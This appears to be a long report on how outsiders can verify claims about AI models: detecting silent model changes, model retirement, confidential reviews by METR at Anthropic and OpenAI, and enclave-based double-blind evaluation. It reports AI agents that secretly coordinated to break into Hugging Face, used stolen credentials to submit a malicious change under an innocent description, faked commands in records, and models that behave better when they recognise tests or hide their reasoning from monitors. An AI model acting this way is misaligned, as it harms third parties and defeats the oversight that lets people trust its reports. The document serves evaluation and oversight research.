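In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each being one model as served by one company. All 31 offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, so the reference was beyond dispute. The test cost less than $1 per endpoint and flagged 11 of the 31. If they used the same 5% threshold as in their simulations, chance would explain only one or two of these. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

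### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A model's answers are a crude way to tell whether it has changed, because each token is a random draw. The probabilities behind the draw contain far more information, and some interfaces return their logarithms, called log probabilities, for the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that the log probabilities for a single token of output are enough to detect a change.

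To test whether a model has changed, checkers send the letter "x" as the prompt, ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers vary at fixed settings, so the checkers repeat the request ten times and average the values for each candidate. They do the same again later. Suppose three candidates had averages of −0.50, −1.40 and −2.90 on Monday, and −0.56, −1.31 and −2.99 on Friday. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.08. Shuffling the requests between the two days many times, and recalculating the mean difference each time, shows how often chance alone would give a mean at least that large.

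The method works because almost any change to a model affects all its parameters a little, and so shifts the probabilities even for a meaningless prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tested how small a change they could detect by making 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models, using fine-tuning, added noise or deleted parameters. They scored each method by the chance that it rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915 and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. A multiple-choice algebra test scored 0.878 but cost over 2,000 times as much to run. The largest of the five models had 8 billion parameters, so these scores may not carry over exactly to frontier models.

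Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. But the interface must return log probabilities, and only 164 of the 710 endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes affected open-weight models hosted by other companies. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where they would have expected about six at the overall average rate. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI kept those models stable, although a GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure did show a change.

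Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. Providers can also obstruct the checks. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own interface, so one-token requests to those models are impossible through OpenRouter.

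### Watching for broken ties

In February 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues published a way to detect model changes without token probabilities. It uses prompts, which they call border inputs, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the answer. Even at the lowest temperature, rounding differences make the answer to such a prompt switch from one run to the next. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the switching stops.

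To set up the test, a checker sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. On most of the services tested, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests. The checker then sends five border inputs 50 times each and records how often each token appears. At every later check, they send the same five inputs three times each and compare the results with this record.

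The test uses five prompts because a single prompt would give far too many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three requests to an unchanged model will all return the same one a quarter of the time, since 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

The method scored 0.9 on the same scale as before when tested on altered copies of nine open-weight models, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. It scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. It did nearly as well as tracking probabilities, and far better than Model Equality Testing on a similar budget.

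In a 23-day trial with daily checks, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. They could confirm one from a public changelog: on 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who did not read the changelog would have kept using the old name and tested the wrong model.

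The trial covered cheap endpoints, mostly far from the frontier. The method also fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first word the customer sees is not the first word the model wrote. This is a serious gap for anyone checking a safety finding, since frontier developers often hide the reasoning of their strongest models.

The table compares the three methods. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices and come from Chauvin's two teams, who designed the two cheaper methods.

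| Method | What the interface must provide | Sensitivity in trials | Cost per year | Results in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers | Catches a typical quantization or watermark 77% of the time | $146 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights |
| Tracking one token | Log probabilities | Can catch one step of fine-tuning | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in over four months |
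| Border inputs | Answers at the lowest temperature, with the first word visible | Usually catches one step of fine-tuning | $2.20 | 8 lasting changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days |

### A failed attempt with token counts

Bo Chen's *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (August 2026) tests whether an even simpler check, comparing token counts, can show that two endpoints serve models from the same family. Many interfaces report how many tokens a prompt contained. Models that divide text into tokens in the same way should report the same counts, apart from a fixed amount for any hidden instructions.

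He sent 30 texts to each of 24 pairs of endpoints and scored each pair by the share of texts that showed the most common difference in counts. On the 12 pairs he used to develop the test, a threshold of 0.725 perfectly separated same-family pairs from the others. He then fixed the threshold, recorded a hash of it, and tried the other 12 pairs. He could score only six of them, mainly because of rate limits and interfaces that left out the counts. Among those six, the test missed two of the four same-family pairs and correctly rejected both unrelated pairs.

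Chen published the failure instead of adjusting the threshold, which makes the study a good example for anyone who proposes a new way to identify models. Six pairs are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but two misses out of four are enough to show that models with different token counts can belong to the same family. Even a perfect version of the test would not detect drift, because a developer can retrain a model without changing how it divides text into tokens. A dishonest provider could also report false counts.

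### Why an unreleased checkpoint has no baseline

Each of the three working methods compares the model with an earlier or trusted sample. Anyone can generate that sample for an open-weight model from the published file, but for a closed model a checker has to collect it from the live service, ideally on the day of release or of their own first test. A team that begins to suspect drift six months later and has no saved sample can't use any of these methods.

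Outsiders cannot collect a baseline for a checkpoint that the developer did not release, so they cannot use these methods to check whether the model on sale is the one that AISI or METR tested.

While they have access, evaluators could record a few border inputs and a few hundred one-word answers to them, at negligible cost, and repeat the requests after release. But OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers the outputs of non-public models, so evaluators might need permission to publish the comparison. A match would be strong evidence that the tested and released models are the same, but a mismatch would mean little. A single step of fine-tuning can cause one, and developers often keep training a model until shortly before release.

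The distance from Model Equality Testing is more useful here because it measures how far apart two models are, though in wording and not ability. So when any of these tests detects a change, the checker still has to repeat the original evaluation to find out whether the change matters.

### How quickly models disappear

Once a developer retires a model, no outsider can repeat the evaluation. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens to published research. The researchers used a language model to read the abstracts of biomedical papers since 2022, picked out the AI models that the papers had used, and looked up release and retirement dates for the 50 most common.

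This gave 8,931 mentions of a model in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the developer had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years of publication. In 2.9%, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. A third of the 172 papers that used it came out after that, presumably because peer review took so long.

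The share is higher for closed commercial models, at about 54% (3,715 of 6,936 mentions). Open-weight models have no retirement date, so all of the mentions at risk are of closed models. The share may rise, because OpenAI had not announced a retirement date for GPT-4o, the second most common model in the study.

Wolfrath and colleagues read only abstracts, which often name a model less precisely than the full paper does. They left out papers that said only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are even harder to reproduce. They also assigned one retirement date to each model, though its dated versions may disappear at different times. Their paper gives two different end dates for the search, March and July 2026. These problems probably don't change the overall finding, but they do make the 41.6% figure imprecise. Biomedical papers also differ from safety evaluations, which evaluators usually publish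 within weeks of a model's release.

Hosted open-weight models can disappear even faster. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own study of whether models find the same structure in a prompt each time they read it. He took his measurements through one commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models he named, including four of the eight in his ranking. It removed the first group five days after he finished.

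Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which he could still use to correct his analysis. He found, for example, that choosing between two equally reasonable ways of merging repeated measurements changed his headline figure by seven percentage points. But the outputs weren't enough to check his earlier claim that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible. He later suspected that his own software had timed out after 60 seconds, but by then the service had retired the DeepSeek model in question, so he could not test this and withdrew the claim.

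### Dated names and published schedules

The simplest precaution is to request and report a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of "GPT-4o". This prevents a developer from moving the checker to a newer version unannounced, and the stable results at OpenAI's endpoints suggest that it works reasonably well there. It doesn't protect against server faults like Anthropic's. Many researchers don't take this step. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) examined 640 papers and found persistent gaps in how they recorded versions.

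Dated model names also have end dates. The table lists some of the end dates that Wolfrath and colleagues collected from developers' pages in July 2026. Developers can change these dates, so a checker should look at the current page before planning a rerun.

| Developer | Retired or due to retire | No date announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1 on 23 October 2026; GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
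| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October 2025; Claude 3 Opus on 5 January 2026; Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026 | |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 September 2025; Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026; Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20 October 2026 | Gemini 2.0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 on 15 May 2026 | |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | | Open-weight models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 |

According to Michaelov and colleagues, a closed developer could solve the problem only by letting users choose an exact version of a model, committing to keep that version available for a reasonable period, and offering some assurance that both promises will hold. To their knowledge, no developer offers all this.

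### Preserved weights and access for researchers

Developers sometimes let researchers keep using a model after ordinary customers lose access. The best-known case is Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would switch Codex off. After researchers who had built published work on the model objected, OpenAI said it would keep it available to those who applied through its research programme. This allowed some work to continue, but only because enough people had complained, and OpenAI still decided who could have access and for how long. Sarkar recounts that when OpenAI later withdrew text-davinci-003, another early model, the researchers Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study.

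In November 2025, Anthropic made a broader commitment to preserve the weights of all the models it has publicly released, and of those it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. A company can reopen access for a later check by a court, a regulator or a second team only if it has kept the weights.

But the promise does not give anyone outside Anthropic the right to run the models. Someone who doubts a published result about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired a week earlier, still cannot prompt it through Anthropic's ordinary service, even though the promise covers its weights. To repeat a test properly, they would also need the system prompt, safeguards and serving software, which the preserved weights do not include.

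The commitment probably also misses many of the checkpoints that outside evaluators test. The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo warned about was never on sale, and the commitment would cover a similar snapshot today only if Anthropic's staff made significant use of it. Some people propose that developers deposit weights with a third party, which would at least remove their power to delete them.

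Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties if the checker keeps a copy, along with its hash and the date and place of download, since the original page may disappear. Checkers should also run the copy themselves where they can, because the 11 Llama endpoints and most of the 37 suspected changes suggest that hosting companies alter open-weight models without saying so. This is easy for a model with 12 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion and needs hardware that few universities have to spare.

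Most confidentiality agreements don't account for how soon closed models are withdrawn. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled it to retire on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. One of OpenAI's published contract excerpts sets a two-year confidentiality period for testers. Suppose a tester under those terms found troubling behaviour in an early GPT-5 checkpoint in July 2025. Without OpenAI's permission, they could not publish the transcripts until July 2027, seven months after outsiders could no longer look for the same behaviour in the released model.

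## Asking a second team to check under the same secrecy

When outsiders can't run a model, a developer can let a second team examine the evidence in confidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a panel for NeurIPS that would work this way, but nobody has set it up yet. The best-documented confidential reviews so far are METR's at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How a confidential review works

In METR's reviews, the developer chose the reviewer. Anthropic sent METR its draft reports, and OpenAI agreed on terms with METR after the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that expected a harsh review could have invited a different reviewer or none at all.

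The developer also decides what the reviewer sees. A reviewer with a private report and internal documents can find weak arguments and contradictions, but is unlikely to notice a missing document unless another one mentions it. It therefore matters whether the reviewer could ask for more documents and whether it received them.

Reviews can involve very different amounts of work. A reviewer may read the developer's argument, reanalyze its raw records or run new tests. METR mostly read Anthropic's arguments and questioned its staff, while at OpenAI it worked from raw transcripts. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on one of its own datasets of model misbehaviour, but dropped the idea because the dataset covered different behaviours from those Anthropic was monitoring for.

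The contract determines what the reviewer may publish, as METR's changing terms with both companies show. Even under strict terms, a reviewer who has the full and public versions of a report can confirm that the public one marks every cut. Outsiders can't make this check, and it reveals nothing confidential. METR did this for Anthropic's 2025 report, where the redactions were small and covered things like how Anthropic filters training data.

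### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage its work, along with a review by its own staff and another by METR (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*).

METR had started work on 20 August with the unredacted draft and Anthropic's proposed cuts. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment depended on, for example that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide an ability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other employees privately. The check was well designed, but METR managed only one interview before publication. METR found no substantial inconsistencies, though the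 employee it interviewed may not have known about a problem.

METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. It mainly disputed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR argued that hiding a bad motive might not be complex, because training could teach a model never to write such thoughts down. After METR's questions, Anthropic had found that training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which made this more plausible.

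METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", a measure of how much more training went into one model than another after accounting for better methods. These estimates supported the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. They were redacted, so readers could not check them either, and METR considered this one of the few material redactions.

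An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published review lists 12, three of them significant, largely because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. The public got a better report but could not see how weak Anthropic's draft had been. METR fixed this problem in its next reviews by publishing two versions of each.

The table summarises four of METR's reviews.

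| Review | What METR saw | What it agreed with | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers, one interview | Risk is very low | The model might hide bad motives without effort |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Risk is very low but not negligible | The model may recognise tests, and little evidence limits what it can do |
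| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Supplementary document, including the staff survey's questions | Risk is very low | Anthropic's evidence does not show this |
| November 2026, automated research by models of mid-July | Private report and extensive internal data | Catastrophic risk was low | The models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

In March, METR commented on all five of Anthropic's redactions. It agreed that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm and that the public would learn little about the risk from them, but it thought Anthropic could safely release some information from one. Anthropic had labelled another redaction as made for public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention operational security.

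METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published what it said only in private correspondence, and some of that was important. For instance, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed, but it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

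In May, METR could read the questions in the staff survey that Anthropic used to argue that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a danger threshold. Five of the 16 respondents first gave an answer that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those exchanges.

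METR accepted the conclusions in March and May partly because of public evidence. In May it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to Anthropic's original report. The deciding evidence was METR's own tests and the model's months in public use without any credible report of it automating a field of research (METR, 2026). Outsiders could weigh most of this evidence themselves. The confidential review mainly added an explanation of the flaws in Anthropic's argument.

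Reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report varied in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. A METR team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's research data before publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November.

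The deeper review found a difference in wording between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it suggested more certainty than Anthropic had.

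*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR's own estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also concluded that no significant bottleneck was likely to stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

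METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A trusted reviewer can report what clear evidence shows, but when the evidence is ambiguous, readers get only the reviewer's interpretation and can't form their own. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal (German translation in uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

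### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test found a way to communicate and together broke into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers then investigated on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation's terms and limits in unusual detail.

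OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test contributed. Six resembled questions in a guide to such investigations that METR had published the day before, and OpenAI added the seventh, about the test.

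The investigators were not asked about three other topics from METR's guide: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies.

The investigators first spent two days at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can show how the attackers behaved, but not what share of the agents joined in. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets together came to about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning.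 OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from the board, making up more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators checked the transcripts against the board by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because many had gaps. These estimates are good evidence that OpenAI did not leave out many of the agents that used the board, although both sets of records came from OpenAI.

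The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

Agents may also have altered some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands that an agent had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were obvious small tests, but more convincing ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over part of the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board's contents, but could not rule it out. It had no transcripts from those later days, which were outside the agreed period.

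The AI agents that did much of the reading for the investigators ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Roughly 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have caught such lies.

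METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI used its right to redact and allowed only 30 in the public report. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the model's. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and METR noted the cut where it occurred. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

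### Whether the investigation was independent

Much of the case against calling this work independent comes from METR's own account. OpenAI invited the investigators, fixed the dates, shaped the questions, and supplied all the records and the model used to read them. METR changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, whereas it had said that OpenAI's reviews of its earlier evaluations did not affect their tone.

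METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been different if it hadn't needed developers to invite it back.

The investigators argue that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable. They also say that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts during an unusually busy period. In a post on Redwood's site, Greenblatt (2026) called the arrangement an excellent precedent for independent investigations of such incidents. METR also wants to reduce the disincentives for companies to disclose incidents voluntarily.

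I think the investigators were right to accept the terms, because otherwise the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its agents' reasoning. The agreed scope is a more serious problem than the redactions. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and was not asked to confirm its claims, so METR's report is a second account of the same events. Readers can compare the two, but METR's report does not confirm that OpenAI's investigation was thorough or that its remedies will work.

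### The cascad service in economics

Economists often work with tax or employment records that they are not allowed to share. *Certify Reproducibility with Confidential Data* (Pérignon et al., 2019) describes how a French certification service called cascad checks such work. A cascad reviewer gets permission to work inside the secure data centre that holds the records, reruns the author's code on the same data, and compares the output with the published results. cascad then issues a certificate that rates how closely they match, so readers who cannot see the records still know whether someone other than the author could reproduce the results.

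The same procedure would suit any finding that an evaluator calculated from stored records. A reviewer could take METR's transcripts, apply its scoring rule and refit its curve without access to the model. A cascad certificate shows only that a calculation can be repeated, so somebody still has to judge whether it was the right one. A recount of the original answers to Anthropic's staff survey would quickly have found the respondent who never answered the key question, but it would have confirmed the other 15 answers, even though "<50%" could have meant a 45% chance.

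Two features of the French arrangement would be harder to copy. First, the data centre belongs to neither the economist who wrote the paper nor the people in the records, so neither can quietly change the files, whereas at OpenAI the company under investigation held the evidence. Second, cascad's reviewers normally rerun ordinary statistical code, which should give the same output each time. When a language model does the scoring, a second run will differ slightly, so the certificate would have to state how much difference is acceptable.

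### Government testers and academic access

Developers could open confidential evidence to more people mainly by relying on government testers with security clearance or by admitting many more academics.

Governments have the stronger case on security. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They identified seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that continues after it should have ended. Even careful organisations face such risks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

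A government institute can keep material in secure buildings and vet its staff, and the law punishes officials who leak secrets. It can also compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of how a weapon works, which most academics could not see. Such an institute also builds up experience, as AISI did by assessing 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

A government decides what its testers look for and what they publish. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems. An American researcher who doubted an American company's claim about its own model might find that CAISI had other priorities. Companies also often don't have to give governments access to their models. Anthropic, for example, released a model without giving it to AISI first.

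Academics can offer more checkers and a wider range of methods, and those who sign no agreement can publish what they like. In the 2023 dispute over whether ChatGPT was getting worse, two Princeton researchers found a flaw in a prime-number test used as evidence because they could examine the test, and nobody had to approve their criticism. However, an academic who tests hazardous abilities through an ordinary account may run into safety filters or lose the account, and usually has less legal protection than an official doing the same work.

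More checkers do not always make up for shallow access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), explains that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better when they do. When Apollo and OpenAI removed the passages in which o3 reasoned about being evaluated, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. This test required the ability to edit the model's reasoning.

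Reading that reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic found that in 0.8% of cases Claude Mythos Preview wrote about being tested, but in 6.5% its internal activity suggested that it suspected a test. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to see internal activity, and to get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show the evaluators don't need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the o3 experiment still supports its argument.

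The better kind of checker depends on the claim. If a developer says that its model can't do something, one academic can refute the claim, at least for that version, by getting the released model to do it, so it helps to have hundreds of people trying. If a developer says that its model does not deceive people, fifty black-box tests may all miss deception because the model recognises each one as a test, in which case one team with deep access is more useful.

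AVERI's researchers and Hurel and colleagues both think outside access can be combined with some secrecy. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to match security measures to the depth of access, for example by giving people only what they need and for a limited time. Their project, which Google supported, didn't cover government regulators, so their paper can't show that governments do this better than universities.

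*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage of AVERI and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should still work if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's six days at OpenAI would be near the bottom, because the investigators depended on OpenAI to supply the records honestly.

One compromise, modelled on the French data centre, would be for academics to work inside a secure facility that the developer does not run. A government institute could host them, as long as it could not veto what they publish except to remove hazardous or secret details. Developers would probably resist sending raw transcripts or unreleased models there. But they already let outsiders examine such material on company premises, so the remaining disagreement is partly about who controls the facility.

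### When two reviewers amount to one check

A second reviewer adds less than people might expect if both reviewers depend on the same evidence. Suppose developers publish 100 flawed safety reports and one reviewer catches the flaw in 80 of them. If a second, equally good reviewer works completely independently, it should catch 16 of the remaining 20, leaving four.

If the first reviewer missed 15 of those 20 because the developer never supplied the document that would have shown the flaw, a second reviewer who gets the same documents will miss the same 15. It will probably catch the other five, so about 15 flawed reports still pass. Readers who see two approvals may think that only 4% of flawed reports pass, when about 15% do.

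Checks can overlap in several ways, as METR's work shows. The Hugging Face report carries the names of METR and Redwood, but the investigators worked as one team, using the same records under the same agreement. In 2025 Anthropic published its internal review alongside METR's, but METR had read Anthropic's draft while working on its own review. Reading the draft probably made METR's review better informed but less independent.

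The AI agents that METR used at OpenAI are an even clearer case. One of them reported that an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. METR thought the summary was misleading because it did not plainly call this deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the episode, that agent showed the same bias more strongly. It said the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

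Shared funding matters too, though probably less than shared access. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and donors had committed about $71 million to it in the six months before August 2026. Offending a developer therefore wouldn't threaten its funding, but it still can't investigate a developer that refuses to let it in. Two reviewers with different donors would both be under pressure not to offend a company if they hoped to return to it. Two reviewers with the same donor could still usefully check each other if one had the developer's records and the other had only the released model.

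Before counting a second review as a separate check, a reader should therefore find out whether the second team:

- received its own records, or the ones the first team had used
- saw the first team's conclusions before reaching its own
- used different software, or a different AI model, to analyze the records
- could publish a disagreement without losing access

A second team that uses the same records as the first can still catch mistakes in the analysis. A university group could reclassify the messages from the Hugging Face incident with another company's model to check METR's account of the agents' motives. But if OpenAI's records were incomplete or an agent had altered them, both teams would be wrong.

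## Proving what was run without revealing it

A confidential reviewer has to trust the records the developer supplies. Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of that trust. They can let a developer prove, without showing anyone the model, that a particular model produced a set of answers. They can also let an evaluator use questions without showing them to the developer.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the underlying difficulty the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs to learn from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the same for the evaluator. The problem exists when each side needs something that the other wants to hide:

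P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

For example, an evaluator needs to know exactly which version of a model it is testing. The owner may prefer to keep that vague, because the details could reveal its methods or because it wants to show evaluators one version and sell another. The evaluator, in turn, may want to hide its scoring code, while the owner needs to know that the code won't copy the model. The definition leaves out the reader of a published result, who sees neither the model nor the questions and wants proof that the answers came from that model.

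Most evaluators now rely on the developer's promise not to log their questions. They could avoid this by running the model themselves, but Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's weights to protect its questions.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

An enclave is protected hardware that runs a program without letting the machine's operator read the program's data. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. Both abilities depend on a secret number that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from this number, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key, which it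 uses to encrypt everything in memory and destroys when the enclave stops.

Trask and colleagues explain how two parties can use this to run a test together:

1. The enclave measures its software. As it starts, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test.
2. The chip signs a report containing these measurements. The report also includes a random number that the checker has just supplied, which shows that it is new, and a public key that the enclave has just created, so that only this enclave can read data encrypted with that key.
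3. Each party works out which measurements to expect. If the software has a reproducible build, anyone can rebuild it from the public source code and get an identical file with the same hash. Without this, a checker would know that the enclave runs some fixed program, but not which one.
4. Each party checks the signature, the random number and the measurements for itself, so neither has to trust the other's check.
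5. If everything matches, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
6. The enclave runs only the code that both parties have approved, and gives the result only to the party or parties they agreed on beforehand.

A common way to combine the measurements is to hash each new one together with the previous total:

new total = H(old total, hash of the next layer)

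If someone changes one line of the operating system, its hash changes, and so does every total after it. The final number in the signed report then does not match the one the evaluator expected, so the evaluator does not send its questions.

Both parties still have to trust the chip manufacturer, because nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the firmware at the lowest level. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer's machine runs the same firmware, so a cloud company can't alter it to attack one customer. To defeat the protection, the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to work together. Enclaves protect less well against intelligence services than against curious companies. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. Attackers can also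 sometimes infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

### Hiding code as well as data

An enclave normally protects one customer from the cloud company, but in a double-blind evaluation it has to keep two customers from seeing each other's secrets.

Two parties can easily check what an enclave is running if both can read the whole program. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each checks that the enclave is running that program and then sends in their balance.

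Testing a model is harder because the developer also doesn't want to show the code that runs it, and the evaluator may not want to show its scoring code. But the evaluator can't safely approve the developer's code without reading it, since one hidden line could copy the questions to where the developer would find them.

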